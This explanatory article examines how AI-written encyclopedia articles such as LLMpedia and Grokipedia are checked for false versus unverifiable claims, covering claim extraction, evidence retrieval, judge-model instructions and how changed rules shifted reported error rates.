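# False and Unverifiable Claims in AI-Written Reference Articles, and the Effect of Self-Grounding

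## What makes a claim false and what makes it unverifiable

An AI-written reference article is an encyclopedia entry written by a large language model instead of a human editor. Millions of these entries now exist, most visibly on Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports that on March 20, 2026, Wikipedia's volunteers accepted a policy that bars editors from using language models to create or rewrite articles, with some exceptions. Their stated reason is that such text often violates Wikipedia's core content policies, one of which is that readers must be able to check what they read.

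A language model learns facts during training, when a program adjusts billions of numerical weights, also called parameters, to make the model better at predicting text. The model can then state many facts without looking anything up, using what researchers call its parametric memory. With retrieval, software first fetches documents, often through a web search, and the model writes with those documents in its input. An article written from parametric memory has no such documents to check, so anyone who doubts a date or a name in it has to search for evidence.

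In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had models from three families write about 1.3 million articles this way, without retrieval. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini wrote about a million, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B wrote about 120,000 each, and smaller runs on chosen topics produced the rest. The main runs began with a single article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and the links in each finished article supplied subjects for the next ones. The result looks much like Wikipedia, though LLMpedia's home page carries a warning that the articles may contain inaccuracies.

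A whole article is hard to rate for accuracy because it can contain dozens of facts, some right and some wrong. Researchers therefore break the text into atomic claims, each of which states one fact and makes sense by itself. For example, the infobox in LLMpedia's article on an academic conference, *Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, gives the frequency as annual and the year of the first meeting as 1962. Those entries would make two atomic claims, since either could be right while the other was wrong. Each claim would have to name the conference, because "it first met in 1962" is unclear outside the article.

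To check a claim, a judge compares it with evidence. The evidence is text such as the Wikipedia article on the same subject or a few selected web pages. The judge is a person or language model that reads the claim and evidence together and gives a verdict. In LLMpedia, the judge is gpt-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, which chooses from three verdicts. "Supported" means that the evidence states or directly implies the claim. "Refuted" means that the evidence contradicts the claim, which is then counted as false. "Insufficient" covers everything else, and claims with this verdict are usually called unverifiable.

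### Truth and verdict

Whether a claim is true depends on the world. The claim that a school opened in 1920 is true if the school opened that year, whatever anyone has written about it. The verdict on a claim also depends on the evidence and the judge, so it can differ from the truth.

Two of the worked examples that Saeed and Razniewski include in the judge's instructions make this easy to see. Both concern the claim that a school dates from 1920. In one, the evidence gives the founding year as 1850, and the right verdict is "refuted". In the other, the evidence mentions only that the school is in Paris and offers art programs, and the right verdict is "insufficient". Now suppose the school really opened in 1850. The claim is equally false both times, but the text about Paris gives the judge no way of finding out, and the false claim ends up as unverifiable. Suppose instead that the school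 did open in 1920. With the text about Paris the verdict is still "insufficient", and a true claim now sits in the same pile as the false one. With the other text the true claim would even come out as refuted, since the mistake would lie in the evidence. (None of this involves any error by the judge, which is a further way for a verdict to go wrong.)

The verdict on a claim can also change over time. Saeed and Razniewski ran their models between January and March 2026, and they point out that a claim nobody could verify then may become verifiable, or refutable, as Wikipedia and the web change.

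An "insufficient" verdict can arise for quite different reasons, and it helps to keep these apart from each other and from plain contradiction.

Contradiction is the simple case, such as when the article gives 1920 as the year the school opened and the evidence gives 1850. A claim counts as "refuted" only if the evidence contains a statement that cannot be true together with the claim. It isn't enough for the evidence to omit a fact one would expect to find there.

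Sometimes a claim is unverifiable only because the checker has not looked at the evidence that would settle it. For the conference article, the judge checked ten claims against Wikipedia and found neither support nor contradiction for six of them. The judge then found support for five of those six in other web pages. Such gaps in Wikipedia are to be expected, because its editors do not try to include every fact that has a source.

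Some claims have no public record. The article on the school might say that its founder chose the art programs over dinner with a friend. If neither of them ever wrote about the evening, the story may be true, but no search will confirm it or rule it out. Invented subjects are an extreme case. In *LLMPEDIA*, a companion paper on the project's public website, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) warn that the chain of links can lead to subjects that do not exist. Hardly anyone publishes a denial that an imaginary school existed, so an article about one could be entirely false without any source contradicting it.

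A checker can rarely tell whether no record exists or the search stopped too early. Saeed and Razniewski looked for web evidence on 433 sampled subjects that had no Wikipedia article, and found no usable page for 28.2% of them. Some of those subjects may not be documented anywhere, while others may appear in books or behind paywalls that the software could not pass. The study excludes all of them from its rates, so their claims do not count as unverifiable. They affect only the coverage, which is the share of subjects for which the search found something to check against.

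Finally, a claim can be too vague or too evaluative to check, such as "The school had a lasting influence on modern art." More evidence would not settle it, because readers could agree on every fact about the school and still disagree about whether its influence was lasting. Some claims about influence can be checked, however. Letters or teaching plans could confirm that the curriculum took ideas from the Bauhaus, the German school of design. Saeed and Razniewski told the judge to skip opinions, hedged language and vague statements when it picked claims out of an article, so most uncheckable sentences of this kind should never be judged. LLMpedia's rates therefore describe the checkable part of each article, and empty praise does not count against an article.

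### An older distinction

The distinction between contradicting a text and going beyond it predates AI encyclopedias. It comes from research on hallucination, the common term for made-up output from a language model. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces the word to work on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez et al., 2020) applied the term to document summaries and distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material from the document, from extrinsic hallucinations, which add material that the document does not contain.

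Ji, Lee, Frieske and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, described intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations in the form that later became standard. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source document, as when the document says the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and a summary says 2021. An extrinsic hallucination can't be checked against the document, as when the summary adds that China has started clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine and the document doesn't mention this. Ji and colleagues note that an extrinsic hallucination is not always an error, because the added fact may be correct.

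"Intrinsic" and "extrinsic" correspond logically to "refuted" and "unverifiable", but the text used for comparison has a different role in each pair. A summary is supposed to stay within the document it summarizes, so an extra fact is a fault even when it is true. An LLMpedia article has no such document. Checkers chose the Wikipedia article as evidence after the model had written its article, so the model broke no instruction by going beyond what Wikipedia covers.

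*HalluLens* (2025) deals with this by changing which text a claim is compared with. It defines an intrinsic hallucination as one that is inconsistent with the input the model received, and an extrinsic hallucination as one that is inconsistent with the model's training data. This separates hallucination from factual error, because a model that accurately repeats an error in its training data has made a false statement without hallucinating. The definition suits people who study why models make things up. It is much less useful to the reader of an encyclopedia article, who usually cannot search the training data and wants to know about the school, not the model. The three verdicts record only how a claim relates to a text that anyone can open, not what caused an error.

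### Counting the verdicts

Let N be the number of claims checked in an article, S the number supported, R the number refuted and U the number unverifiable, so that N = S + R + U. Saeed and Razniewski then use four measures:

- True rate = S / N
- False rate = R / N
- Unverifiable rate = U / N
- Precision = S / (S + R)

The three rates add up to 100%. Precision excludes unverifiable claims and gives the share of supported claims among those the judge could decide from the evidence. "True rate" is a slightly generous name, since it measures support rather than truth.

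For the conference article, Saeed and Razniewski report 4 supported claims, 0 refuted and 6 unverifiable when checked against Wikipedia. With evidence from a curated list of websites, five of the six unverifiable claims became supported. If the four claims that Wikipedia supported keep their verdict, the supported count rises to 9 and the unverifiable count falls to 1, while the refuted count stays at 0.

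| Evidence | True rate | False rate | Unverifiable rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 4/10 = 40% | 0/10 = 0% | 6/10 = 60% | 4/4 = 100% |
| Wikipedia and curated web pages | 9/10 = 90% | 0/10 = 0% | 1/10 = 10% | 9/9 = 100% |

The article was the same in both rows. The true rate more than doubled because the judge had more to read, and precision stayed at 100%.

By these formulas, a single article's true rate equals its precision multiplied by the share of its claims that the evidence either supports or contradicts. With Wikipedia as evidence, that is 100% × 40% = 40%. A low true rate can therefore come from many contradictions or from many gaps in the evidence, and only the false and unverifiable rates show which. Precision is easy to misread by itself because it leaves out unverifiable claims. An article with one supported claim and nine unverifiable ones has a precision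 of 100%, even if all nine were invented.

The unverifiable rate is also the width of the range in which the share of true claims could lie. If every verdict of "supported" was correct, then checking against Wikipedia alone showed that between 40% and 100% of the ten claims were true. The extra web pages narrowed this to between 90% and 100%. Other articles may well not give the same result, because this is one article, picked for a demonstration, about a conference whose members put a great deal of material online. The example shows that unverifiable claims can be mostly true, but it can't be used to estimate how often they are.

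For larger samples, Saeed and Razniewski calculate each measure for each article and then average the results, so every article has the same weight. This can affect precision. Suppose one article has 9 supported claims and 1 refuted, for a precision of 90%, and another has 1 supported, 1 refuted and 8 unverifiable, for a precision of 50%. The average is 70%, but pooling the claims of both articles would give 10 out of 12, or 83%. The average is lower because the second article's two claims with a definite answer count as much as the first article's ten.

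### What a reader can do about it

In April 2024, Wikipedia's verifiability policy required that other people be able to check that information comes from a reliable source. Even an editor who was sure of a fact could not add it unless a reliable source had already published it. An earlier version of the policy page said that "the threshold for inclusion is verifiability, not truth". Whoever added material had to show that it was verifiable, and other editors could remove an uncited statement or temporarily mark it "citation needed". Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales had argued in 2006 that marking was too lenient for things people had merely heard somewhere, and that editors should remove them "aggressively". Wikipedia still required reliable and verifiable third-party sources in 2026, according to ACS's *Wikipedia bans AI generated articles*.

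"Verifiable" has a broader meaning on Wikipedia than in LLMpedia. Wikipedia requires only that a reliable published source exists, even if the article doesn't cite it and it is in a public archive or on a tombstone. LLMpedia counts a claim as unverifiable when one Wikipedia article, or a few web pages, didn't settle it. Many such claims could meet Wikipedia's standard if somebody found the source, and the five about the conference probably would. LLMpedia is less strict in another respect, because its judge accepts a Wikipedia article as support, while Wikipedia's own policy forbids editors to cite Wikipedia.

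Evidence that contradicts a claim in an AI-written article usually also contains the correction. A reader who finds 1850 in a reliable history of the school, for example, can replace the article's 1920 and cite the book. If the evidence doesn't address the claim, the reader can only keep a statement that may be false, delete one that may be true, or go on searching without knowing whether there is anything to find. The reader could ask a human contributor where the fact came from, but a model that wrote from parametric memory wasn't consulting a source, and if it names one on request, the reader has to check that too.

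A reader who never checks anything is better off with an unverifiable claim, which may well be right, than with a contradicted one, which is very probably wrong. But a review that compares articles with sources can remove only the errors that the sources expose. In LLMpedia's random sample of GPT-5-mini articles, the judge found 1.2% of claims false and 30.5% unverifiable. An editor who corrected every false claim in that sample would still leave any errors in the unverifiable claims, which make up nearly a third of the total.

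## How an article's claims are extracted and checked

The figures of 1.2% false and 30.5% unverifiable come from an automated audit of a small part of LLMpedia. Saeed and Razniewski checked 20,092 claims from GPT-5-mini's articles on 2,010 subjects. The audit has several steps, each of which leaves something out.

### Picking the claims

The judge, gpt-4.1-nano, first reads an article and lists up to ten atomic claims. The 2,010 subjects yielded 20,092 claims, an average of just under ten, so nearly every article reached the limit.

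The limit keeps the audit affordable but leaves most of each article unchecked. In a comparison of the three model families, GPT-5-mini's articles averaged 885 words. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) split ChatGPT's biographies of about 155 words into about 35 facts each. At that density, an 885-word article would contain about 200 facts, and ten claims would cover about a twentieth of them.

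The unchecked part of an article may also be less accurate. In biographies written by all three systems that Min and colleagues tested, Wikipedia supported later facts less often than earlier ones. They suggest that this is because openings tend to contain facts common in training data, such as nationality and profession, and because early mistakes lead to later ones. If the LLMpedia judge takes its ten claims mainly from the top of an article, its rates are too favorable.

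The judge also skips hedged statements, so if a model hedges whenever it is unsure, the judge checks only its more confident claims. This is arguably a fair way to score the model, but a reader told that a school "may have opened around 1920" could easily remember the date without the "may".

### Finding the evidence

Software then searches for evidence using only the subject's name. A search that included the article's claims would tend to return pages that agree with them, so the article would influence the evidence that the judge checks it against.

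The drawback is that the page that would settle a claim is often about another subject. Min and colleagues cite the claim that Zamfir Arbore was on the staff of the newspaper *Românul*. Wikipedia confirms this on the newspaper's page but not on Arbore's, and a human annotator wrongly marked the claim as unsupported. LLMpedia's check against Wikipedia could miss such evidence in the same way, because the judge is given only the subject's own article. A name alone can also lead to the wrong subject, such as Dresden in Maine instead of the German city.

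Saeed and Razniewski use two tiers of evidence. Tier 1 is the full Wikipedia article on the subject, which the software downloads after following any redirect from one name to another. In a random sample of 1,000 GPT-5-mini articles, the software found a Wikipedia article for 567 of the subjects. The rates of 1.2% and 30.5% apply only to those 567.

Tier 2 is the web. The software searches with whichever of four search services is available and scores each result from 0 to 100 by its domain. A page needs at least 60 to count as evidence. Saeed and Razniewski set scores for 133 domains, including Britannica (100), Reuters (94) and the health site WebMD (72). Any unlisted .edu, .gov or .org address automatically gets 70 and passes, while other unlisted sites get 35 and fail. Anyone can register a .org address, so the software can accept a hobbyist's .org page and reject a specialist publisher's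 page on an unlisted .com domain.

The software blocks Wikipedia and its sister sites because the check is meant to use sources beyond Wikipedia. It also blocks search engines, social media, online shops and the AI answer engine Perplexity. The list of blocked domains does not cover copies of Wikipedia text on other sites.

From the results that remain, the software tries up to three pages, starting with the highest-scoring domain. Each score applies to a whole domain, so a Reuters story that mentions a school in passing comes before a full history of the school on an unlisted .org site. The software discards paywall notices, access-denied messages and pages shorter than 200 characters. If it cannot fetch a full page, it uses the snippet, the short extract that a search engine shows with each link. Several high-scoring sources, including *The Wall Street Journal* and the journal archive JSTOR,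 keep much of their text behind paywalls, so the judge may get only a sentence or two from a long article that would have settled the claim. Subjects for which the software finds nothing usable affect only the coverage.

Finally, the judge gives each claim one of the three verdicts. Saeed and Razniewski compared a sample of these verdicts with human ones and averaged the verdict rates by article.

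LLMpedia's *Factuality Evaluation* page lists 17,224 supported verdicts, 254 refuted and 15,390 unverifiable. That makes 32,868 verdicts for 20,092 claims, because the judge checked many claims twice, once against Wikipedia and once against web pages. Dividing 254 by 20,092 would therefore not give the share of claims that are false.

### Two labels or three

LLMpedia's three verdicts are not the only way to sort claims, and the choice of labels has a large effect on what a score means. Suppose the only evidence about a school is the sentence "The school, which is in Paris, opened in 1850." An article makes three claims:

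- The school is in Paris.
- The school opened in 1920.
- The school's first director was a painter.

The evidence supports the Paris claim, contradicts the 1920 claim and does not mention the director.

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) contains 185,445 short claims, which annotators produced by rewriting and altering sentences from Wikipedia and then labeled Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo. The standard for contradiction was strict. A sentence that calls Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can hold two citizenships, so the right label is NotEnoughInfo. Even with these guidelines, when five annotators labeled the same claims, their agreement was 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

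FActScore, five years later, labels relevant facts only as Supported or Not-supported. The score is the share of a text's facts that a chosen source supports. The three claims about the school would score one in three, or 33%. If the article replaced the claim about the painter with a second wrong date, the score would still be 33%, although the number of contradicted claims would double.

Min and colleagues had some reason to combine the two cases. They tested biographies of people who have Wikipedia pages, where a fact's absence can suggest that it is false. They examined 30 Not-supported facts from Perplexity's answers. Wikipedia directly contradicted 13 and did not mention another seven, and the remaining ten included subjective statements and annotators' mistakes. Min and colleagues call the seven "page-level contradictions" because Wikipedia would often have included such facts if they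 were true. This inference is reasonable for the claim that the actress Julia Faye's notable films include *Cleopatra* (1934), since neither her page nor the film's page mentions the other, but weak for the claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan has donated to charity, which an encyclopedia could easily leave out.

SAFE, a checker that Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, kept two labels but changed the evidence. According to *HalluLens*, it splits a text into individual facts and checks them with Google Search instead of a fixed reference. If a web page confirmed that the school's first director was a painter, the claim would be labelled Supported. If no page did, it would be labelled Not Supported, like the wrong date. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with a search of Wikipedia and compared the results with SAFE's. The correlation was 0.93 for the number of Supported facts but 0.82 for the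 number of Not Supported ones, as one would expect if failing to find support depends more on where the checker searches than finding it does.

FActScore and SAFE also try to check almost everything in a text. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, objected that this penalizes models for sentences that were never factual claims. SAFE had extracted "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number" as facts to check. VeriScore extracts only claims about a particular event or state that outside sources could settle, and it skips opinions, advice and fiction. It would keep all three claims about the school but ignore a sentence about the school's "lasting influence", much as LLMpedia's judge should. VeriScore searches quite differently from the judge, using each claim as a Google query and reading up to ten results. This makes it more likely to find a page about the specific detail, but the claim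 also influences which pages it finds.

Song and colleagues first had people give each of 320 claims one of three verdicts. The annotators judged 176 claims supported (55%), 9 contradicted (2.8%) and 135 inconclusive (42%). Because contradictions were rare, Song and colleagues merged them with the inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" label. Language models also did worse when asked to choose among three verdicts than between two.

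The merger makes the score easy to misread. Of the 144 claims that would count as unsupported, the search results contradicted nine and were inconclusive on the other 135, so treating "45% unsupported" as an error rate would overstate how many claims were found to be false. No fixed correction would recover the false rate, because contradictions made up 6% of the unsupported claims here but 43% in the small sample from FActScore, where the subjects all had Wikipedia pages. Song and colleagues' result lends some support to LLMpedia's pattern of few contradictions and many unverifiable claims, since it came from human annotators and not from LLMpedia's judge.

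VeriScore takes about 60 calls to models and search services, or roughly 100 seconds, to check a typical answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFastScore*, trained a small Llama model on VeriScore's output to extract and check all the claims in one pass. This was 6.6 times faster, and its scores for individual answers correlated with VeriScore's at 0.80. But the training examples had only the labels Supported and Unsupported, so the faster model, like VeriScore, cannot separate contradicted claims from inconclusive ones.

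Checkers from 2026 still differ. *EAVer* (2026), which groups related claims and reuses evidence between them, has two labels. *ElementCheck* (2026) has three, and it puts a claim under "not enough evidence" if some sources support part of it and others contradict that part. *OpenFC* (2026) adds a fourth label, "Conflicting Evidence", for disagreement between sources. With the single sentence about the school as evidence, the labels would come out as follows:

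| Checker | Is in Paris | Opened in 1920 | First director was a painter |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (2018) | Supported | Refuted | NotEnoughInfo |
| FActScore (2023) | Supported | Not-supported | Not-supported |
| SAFE (2024) | Supported | Not Supported | Not Supported |
| VeriScore (2024) | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| VeriFastScore (2025) | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| EAVer (2026) | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
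| ElementCheck (2026) | Support | Refute | Not enough evidence |
| OpenFC (2026) | Supported | Refuted | Not enough evidence |
| LLMpedia (2026) | Supported | Refuted | Insufficient |

Recent human checks also suggest that a failure to find support is less reliable than a finding of support. For *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), annotators rechecked claims that VeriScore had labeled, with "Cannot tell from evidence" as a third option. Where they reached a consensus, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) similarly keeps the verdict with evidence when one annotator finds evidence for or against a claim and another chooses NotEnoughInfo. Its annotators' final labels were Supported for 48.6% of claims and Refuted for 13.1%. This contradicted share is much larger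 than in Song and colleagues' sample, so contradictions are not always rare, and a two-label score would not show the difference.

### When the reference is wrong

All of these checkers can mark a false claim as supported if the evidence contains the same mistake. FActScore's definition assumes that its source does not contradict itself. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) measured how often Wikipedia contradicts itself.

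Semnani and colleagues built CLAIRE, a system in which a language model takes a fact from Wikipedia and repeatedly searches the rest of the encyclopedia for anything that contradicts it. CLAIRE keeps looking even after it finds a supporting passage, at which point an ordinary fact-checker can stop. They ran it on 700 atomic facts drawn at random from the November 1, 2024 version of the English Wikipedia. CLAIRE flagged 44 of the facts as possibly inconsistent, and a manual check confirmed 23.

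That is 3.3% of the sample, with a 99% confidence interval from 1.6% to 5.0%. Semnani and colleagues treat the estimate as a lower bound because CLAIRE can miss contradictions. The estimate also leaves out errors that Wikipedia repeats consistently. A contradiction does not show which of the two statements is wrong, so 3.3% is not simply the share of Wikipedia's facts that are false.

One of their examples is the French title Duke of Châtellerault. A table in Wikipedia's article on the title gave its creation date as 1492, the year the first duke was born, while the text gave the correct date, 1515. A judge that relied on the table would mark a correct claim of 1515 as false and an incorrect claim of 1492 as supported. In a separate collection of 331 inconsistent facts, 55% of the inconsistencies involved numbers, many of them years that differed by one.

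Benchmark labels can also depend on which source the annotators used. In FEVEROUS, a successor to FEVER that also uses Wikipedia's tables, 7.3% of the claims labeled as supported could have received the opposite label if the annotators had used a different Wikipedia article.

These errors are large enough to matter when the measured false rate is 1.2%. They do not show that the 1.2% is mostly noise, because a contradiction in Wikipedia affects a verdict only if the model makes a claim on that point and the judge relies on the wrong passage. But an error in Wikipedia can also lead the judge to accept a false claim. Developers train language models on Wikipedia, so a model could learn the date 1492 from the table and repeat it in an article. A judge that checked the article against the same table would then count the claim as supported.

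## How the judge's instructions move claims between false and unverifiable

Saeed and Razniewski have published two versions of the LLMpedia paper, with very different false rates. The first version, from March 2026, reported that 9.8% of the claims in a random sample of GPT-5-mini's articles were false and 15.5% were unverifiable, with Wikipedia as evidence. The revised version reported 1.2% false and 30.5% unverifiable. Both versions used gpt-4.1-nano as the judge and the same three verdicts. The rates most likely differ because Saeed and Razniewski changed the judge's instructions for claims that the evidence does not mention.

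### When the evidence does not mention a claim

The judge's instructions, printed in the revised paper, require a verdict of "insufficient", never "refuted", when the evidence does not address the claim. The worked example illustrates this rule with a claim about a school's founding year and a text that mentions only Paris and art programs. Without the rule, a judge might call the claim refuted, assuming that a text about a school would give the founding year if the claim were right.

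That example is easy because the text contains no date at all. A harder case is an article that names a school director who is missing from a list in the evidence. If the list includes every director the school has ever had, "refuted" would be reasonable, even though the evidence never mentions this person. If the list covers only notable directors, the verdict should be "insufficient". Similarly, evidence that describes a fire at the school in 1905 rules out an opening in 1920, even though it gives no opening date. A judge that applies the rule too literally would call all three claims unverifiable, and a judge with no rule might call all three false.

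Saeed and Razniewski also corrected the parser, the software that reads the judge's answers. The correction changed 2.3% of the refuted verdicts, far too few to explain the gap between the two versions. Removing that share of refuted verdicts would lower a false rate of 9.8% only to about 9.6%.

### The same thousand subjects in both versions

Both versions of the paper include a test on a fixed list of subjects, which makes a better comparison than the two random samples because those contain different articles. Wikipedia covered 613 of the 1,000 subjects in the first random sample and 567 in the later one. For the fixed list, Saeed and Razniewski collected 1,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia titles that also had an article on Grokipedia. They downloaded Grokipedia's articles from the live site and had GPT-5-mini write an article on each subject. The judge checked up to ten claims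 from every article against Wikipedia. Wikipedia covers these subjects at length, so its gaps should matter less here than almost anywhere else.

| System | Version | True | False | Unverifiable | False plus unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMpedia | First | 84.0% | 8.4% | 7.6% | 16.0% |
| LLMpedia | Revised | 85.9% | 0.8% | 13.3% | 14.1% |
| Grokipedia | First | 70.0% | 20.3% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
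| Grokipedia | Revised | 79.1% | 1.8% | 19.1% | 20.9% |

(The true rates in the revised rows are what remains after subtracting the other two rates from 100%.)

Both false rates fell by more than 90%. The last column gives the share of claims for which the judge found no support. This share should be less sensitive to the rule, because it doesn't change when a claim moves from "refuted" to "insufficient". It fell only slightly for LLMpedia, from 16.0% to 14.1%, but substantially for Grokipedia, from 30.0% to 20.9%.

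LLMpedia ranks ahead of Grokipedia in both versions, with a higher true rate and a false rate less than half of Grokipedia's. But its lead in the true rate shrank from 14.0 percentage points to 6.8, and the gap between the false rates shrank from 11.9 points to 1.0.

Precision changed even more. The first version reported 89.8% for LLMpedia and 76.7% for Grokipedia, and Saeed and Razniewski presented this 13-point lead as a main result. The revised averages imply roughly 99% and 98%. The implied share of Grokipedia's decidable claims that are wrong therefore falls from nearly one in four to about one in fifty.

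The ratio of unverifiable to false claims also depends on the version. In their companion paper, Saeed and Razniewski describe the dominant failure of a model's long-form writing as "silence, not error". On the thousand titles, this holds only in the revised version, where LLMpedia has about 17 unverifiable claims for every false one. In the first version, false claims slightly outnumbered unverifiable ones in LLMpedia's articles and outnumbered them two to one in Grokipedia's. On the random sample, unverifiable claims outnumbered false ones in both versions, but by much less in the first.

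The first version tested whether Grokipedia was losing marks for correct facts that Wikipedia leaves out. Saeed and Razniewski repeated the check with curated web pages as evidence. Grokipedia's precision only rose from 76.7% to 76.8%, and they concluded that its deficit was real. But the same judge did both checks. If it counted facts missing from Wikipedia as contradicted, it probably did the same with facts missing from the web pages, so the second check can't rule out this error.

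### Did the instruction cause the change?

We can only infer that Saeed and Razniewski changed the instruction, because the first version of the paper prints the prompts for writing articles and choosing links but no prompt for checking claims. It therefore doesn't show how the judge was supposed to treat evidence that neither supports nor contradicts a claim.

The LLMpedia figures fit the inference fairly well. The false rate fell by 7.6 points, and the unverifiable rate, which the rule should raise, rose by three quarters as much (5.7 points). Grokipedia's figures fit less well. Its false rate fell by 18.5 points, but its unverifiable rate rose by only 9.4, and its true rate rose by 9.1. A rule about claims that the evidence doesn't address should not lead the judge to find more claims supported, so something else probably changed too. The Grokipedia texts differ slightly in length between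 the versions, which suggests that Saeed and Razniewski did not use identical copies. The judge may also have picked different claims, or had looser instructions about what counts as support. However, a slight difference in length could hardly cut a false rate from 20.3% to 1.8%, and it could not affect LLMpedia's articles.

Occasional slips by the judge are not a good explanation either. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) measured how often judges make this kind of mistake by giving each judge 300 claims with passages written for other claims instead of the relevant evidence. A judge that relied on the passages should have declined to decide almost every time. A 9-billion-parameter model still decided 43 claims, labeling 32 refuted and 11 supported. A 27-billion-parameter model decided 21, labeling 14 refuted.

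The smaller model therefore refuted about 11% of claims that its evidence did not cover. In the revised check of the thousand titles, about 14% of LLMpedia's claims lacked support. If the first judge had wrongly refuted 11% of those, the false rate would have been about 1.5 points too high. To produce the full drop of 7.6 points, it would have had to refute more than half of them. An error rate that high looks more like the result of a different rule, or no rule, than of occasional mistakes. The comparison is rough because the models and the evidence were different, and it may be easier to notice that passages are irrelevant than that a long Wikipedia article omits one detail. A direct test would give the same judge the same claims and evidence under both sets of instructions.

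The experiment also suggests one cause of the mistake. Of the smaller model's 43 verdicts, 27 matched the correct label for the claim, even though the model had not seen the evidence for it. Some of these were presumably lucky guesses, but a judge may also label a claim false based on its training instead of the evidence. Such a verdict can be factually correct and still misstate what the evidence shows. If LLMpedia's judge does this, its false rate partly measures what gpt-4.1-nano learned in training.

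### What a clear rule cannot fix

Judges do not always follow explicit instructions. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, tested judges on AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims whose labels include "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence". The judges chose "not enough evidence" for only 69% of the claims that should have received it. On 150 claims with conflicting evidence, four recent models gave a one-sided verdict between 21.3% and 48.0% of the time, although the prompt forbade it and gave three examples of the right label. One possible cause, which Xu mentions but does not test, is that training often scores an admission of ignorance no better than a wrong answer. Some of the apparent mistakes may be debatable. AVeriTeC's annotators showed substantial agreement on verdicts overall, but its creators did not report agreement for each label, and Xu did not finish an independent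 recheck.

A strict rule can also make a judge too quick to call claims unverifiable. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) examined 33 claims that a fact-checking system marked "not enough information" despite having all the evidence needed to decide them. In some cases, the evidence showed that a story came from a satirical or fabricated news site. The reference label was "refuted", but the judge answered that the passages did not discuss the event itself. The study treats this as a question of policy, which seems right. Proof that a satirical site made up a story is good reason to reject the story, but it does not state that the event did not happen. Under LLMpedia's rule, a judge could reasonably call the claim unverifiable.

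Only about half of the 33 verdicts came from the judge. In the other cases, an automatic check had withdrawn the judge's answer. In five of the withdrawn answers, the judge's reasoning concluded that the claim was refuted, but the verdict field contained "supported". A parser that reads only that field would record these claims as supported, which would raise LLMpedia's true rate, not its unverifiable rate.

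Missing information can also make a judge too trusting. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), researchers asked judges whether cited documents were still in force or had been replaced, and deleted some replacements from the record that the judges consulted. When the record stated only that no replacement was recorded, which was true, the judges missed many replaced documents that they had caught from the texts alone. When the researchers labeled the record as unverified or incomplete, three of the four judges mostly returned to their earlier results, including the false alarms. Encyclopedia articles rarely carry such a label, so a judge has to decide how much an omission means.

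### The check against a human annotator

The revised paper compares the judge with one human annotator on two samples, of 99 and 30 claims. Saeed and Razniewski balanced the samples by the judge's verdict, so the larger has 33 supported, 33 refuted and 33 insufficient claims, and the smaller has ten of each. The reported results contain two errors that readers can find with simple arithmetic.

The reported figures for the larger sample conflict. The annotator is reported to have agreed with 27 of the judge's 33 refuted verdicts (82%), but to have called only 24 claims refuted in total, with 37 supported and 38 insufficient. If the total of 24 is right, the annotator agreed with at most 24 of the 33 (73%).

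For the smaller sample, the paper reports 93.3% agreement on a group of ten claims, which is impossible because the rate for ten claims must be a multiple of 10%. Agreement on 28 out of 30 claims would give 93.3%, but that can't be the overall result either. The annotator marked 13 claims as supported, 7 as refuted and 10 as insufficient, while the judge marked 10 as refuted. The annotator must therefore have disagreed with at least three of the judge's refuted verdicts, so the two agreed on at most 27 of the 30 claims.

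These may be slips in preparing the paper, and they don't show that the judge is bad. But in the reported totals, the annotator found fewer contradictions than the judge in both samples (24 against 33, and 7 against 10), so the judge may still be marking some claims as refuted too readily, even with the rule. If 27% of the refuted verdicts were wrong, the overall false rate would fall only slightly, from 1.2% to about 0.9%.

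Contradictions that the judge missed matter much more, and a balanced sample understates their importance. Refuted verdicts are a third of the validation sample, but on LLMpedia's evaluation page they are 254 of 32,868 verdicts, or 0.8%. Balancing is a sensible way to test refuted verdicts, since a random sample of 99 would contain about one. But errors that cancel out in the balanced sample may not cancel out in the full audit.

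Suppose the annotator had found that 2 of the 33 refuted verdicts should have been "insufficient" and 2 of the 33 insufficient verdicts should have been "refuted". The two errors would cancel in the sample, and both the judge and the annotator would count 33 refuted claims. Among 10,000 claims from the random audit, about 120 are refuted and 3,050 are insufficient. At the same error rates, about 7 claims would leave the refuted group and 185 would join it, raising the total to about 298 and the false rate from 1.2% to 3.0%.

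More generally, let *a* be the share of refuted verdicts that are right, *m* the share of insufficient verdicts where the evidence really contradicts the claim, and *s* the same share for supported verdicts. Then:

Corrected false rate = 1.2% × *a* + 30.5% × *m* + 68.4% × *s*

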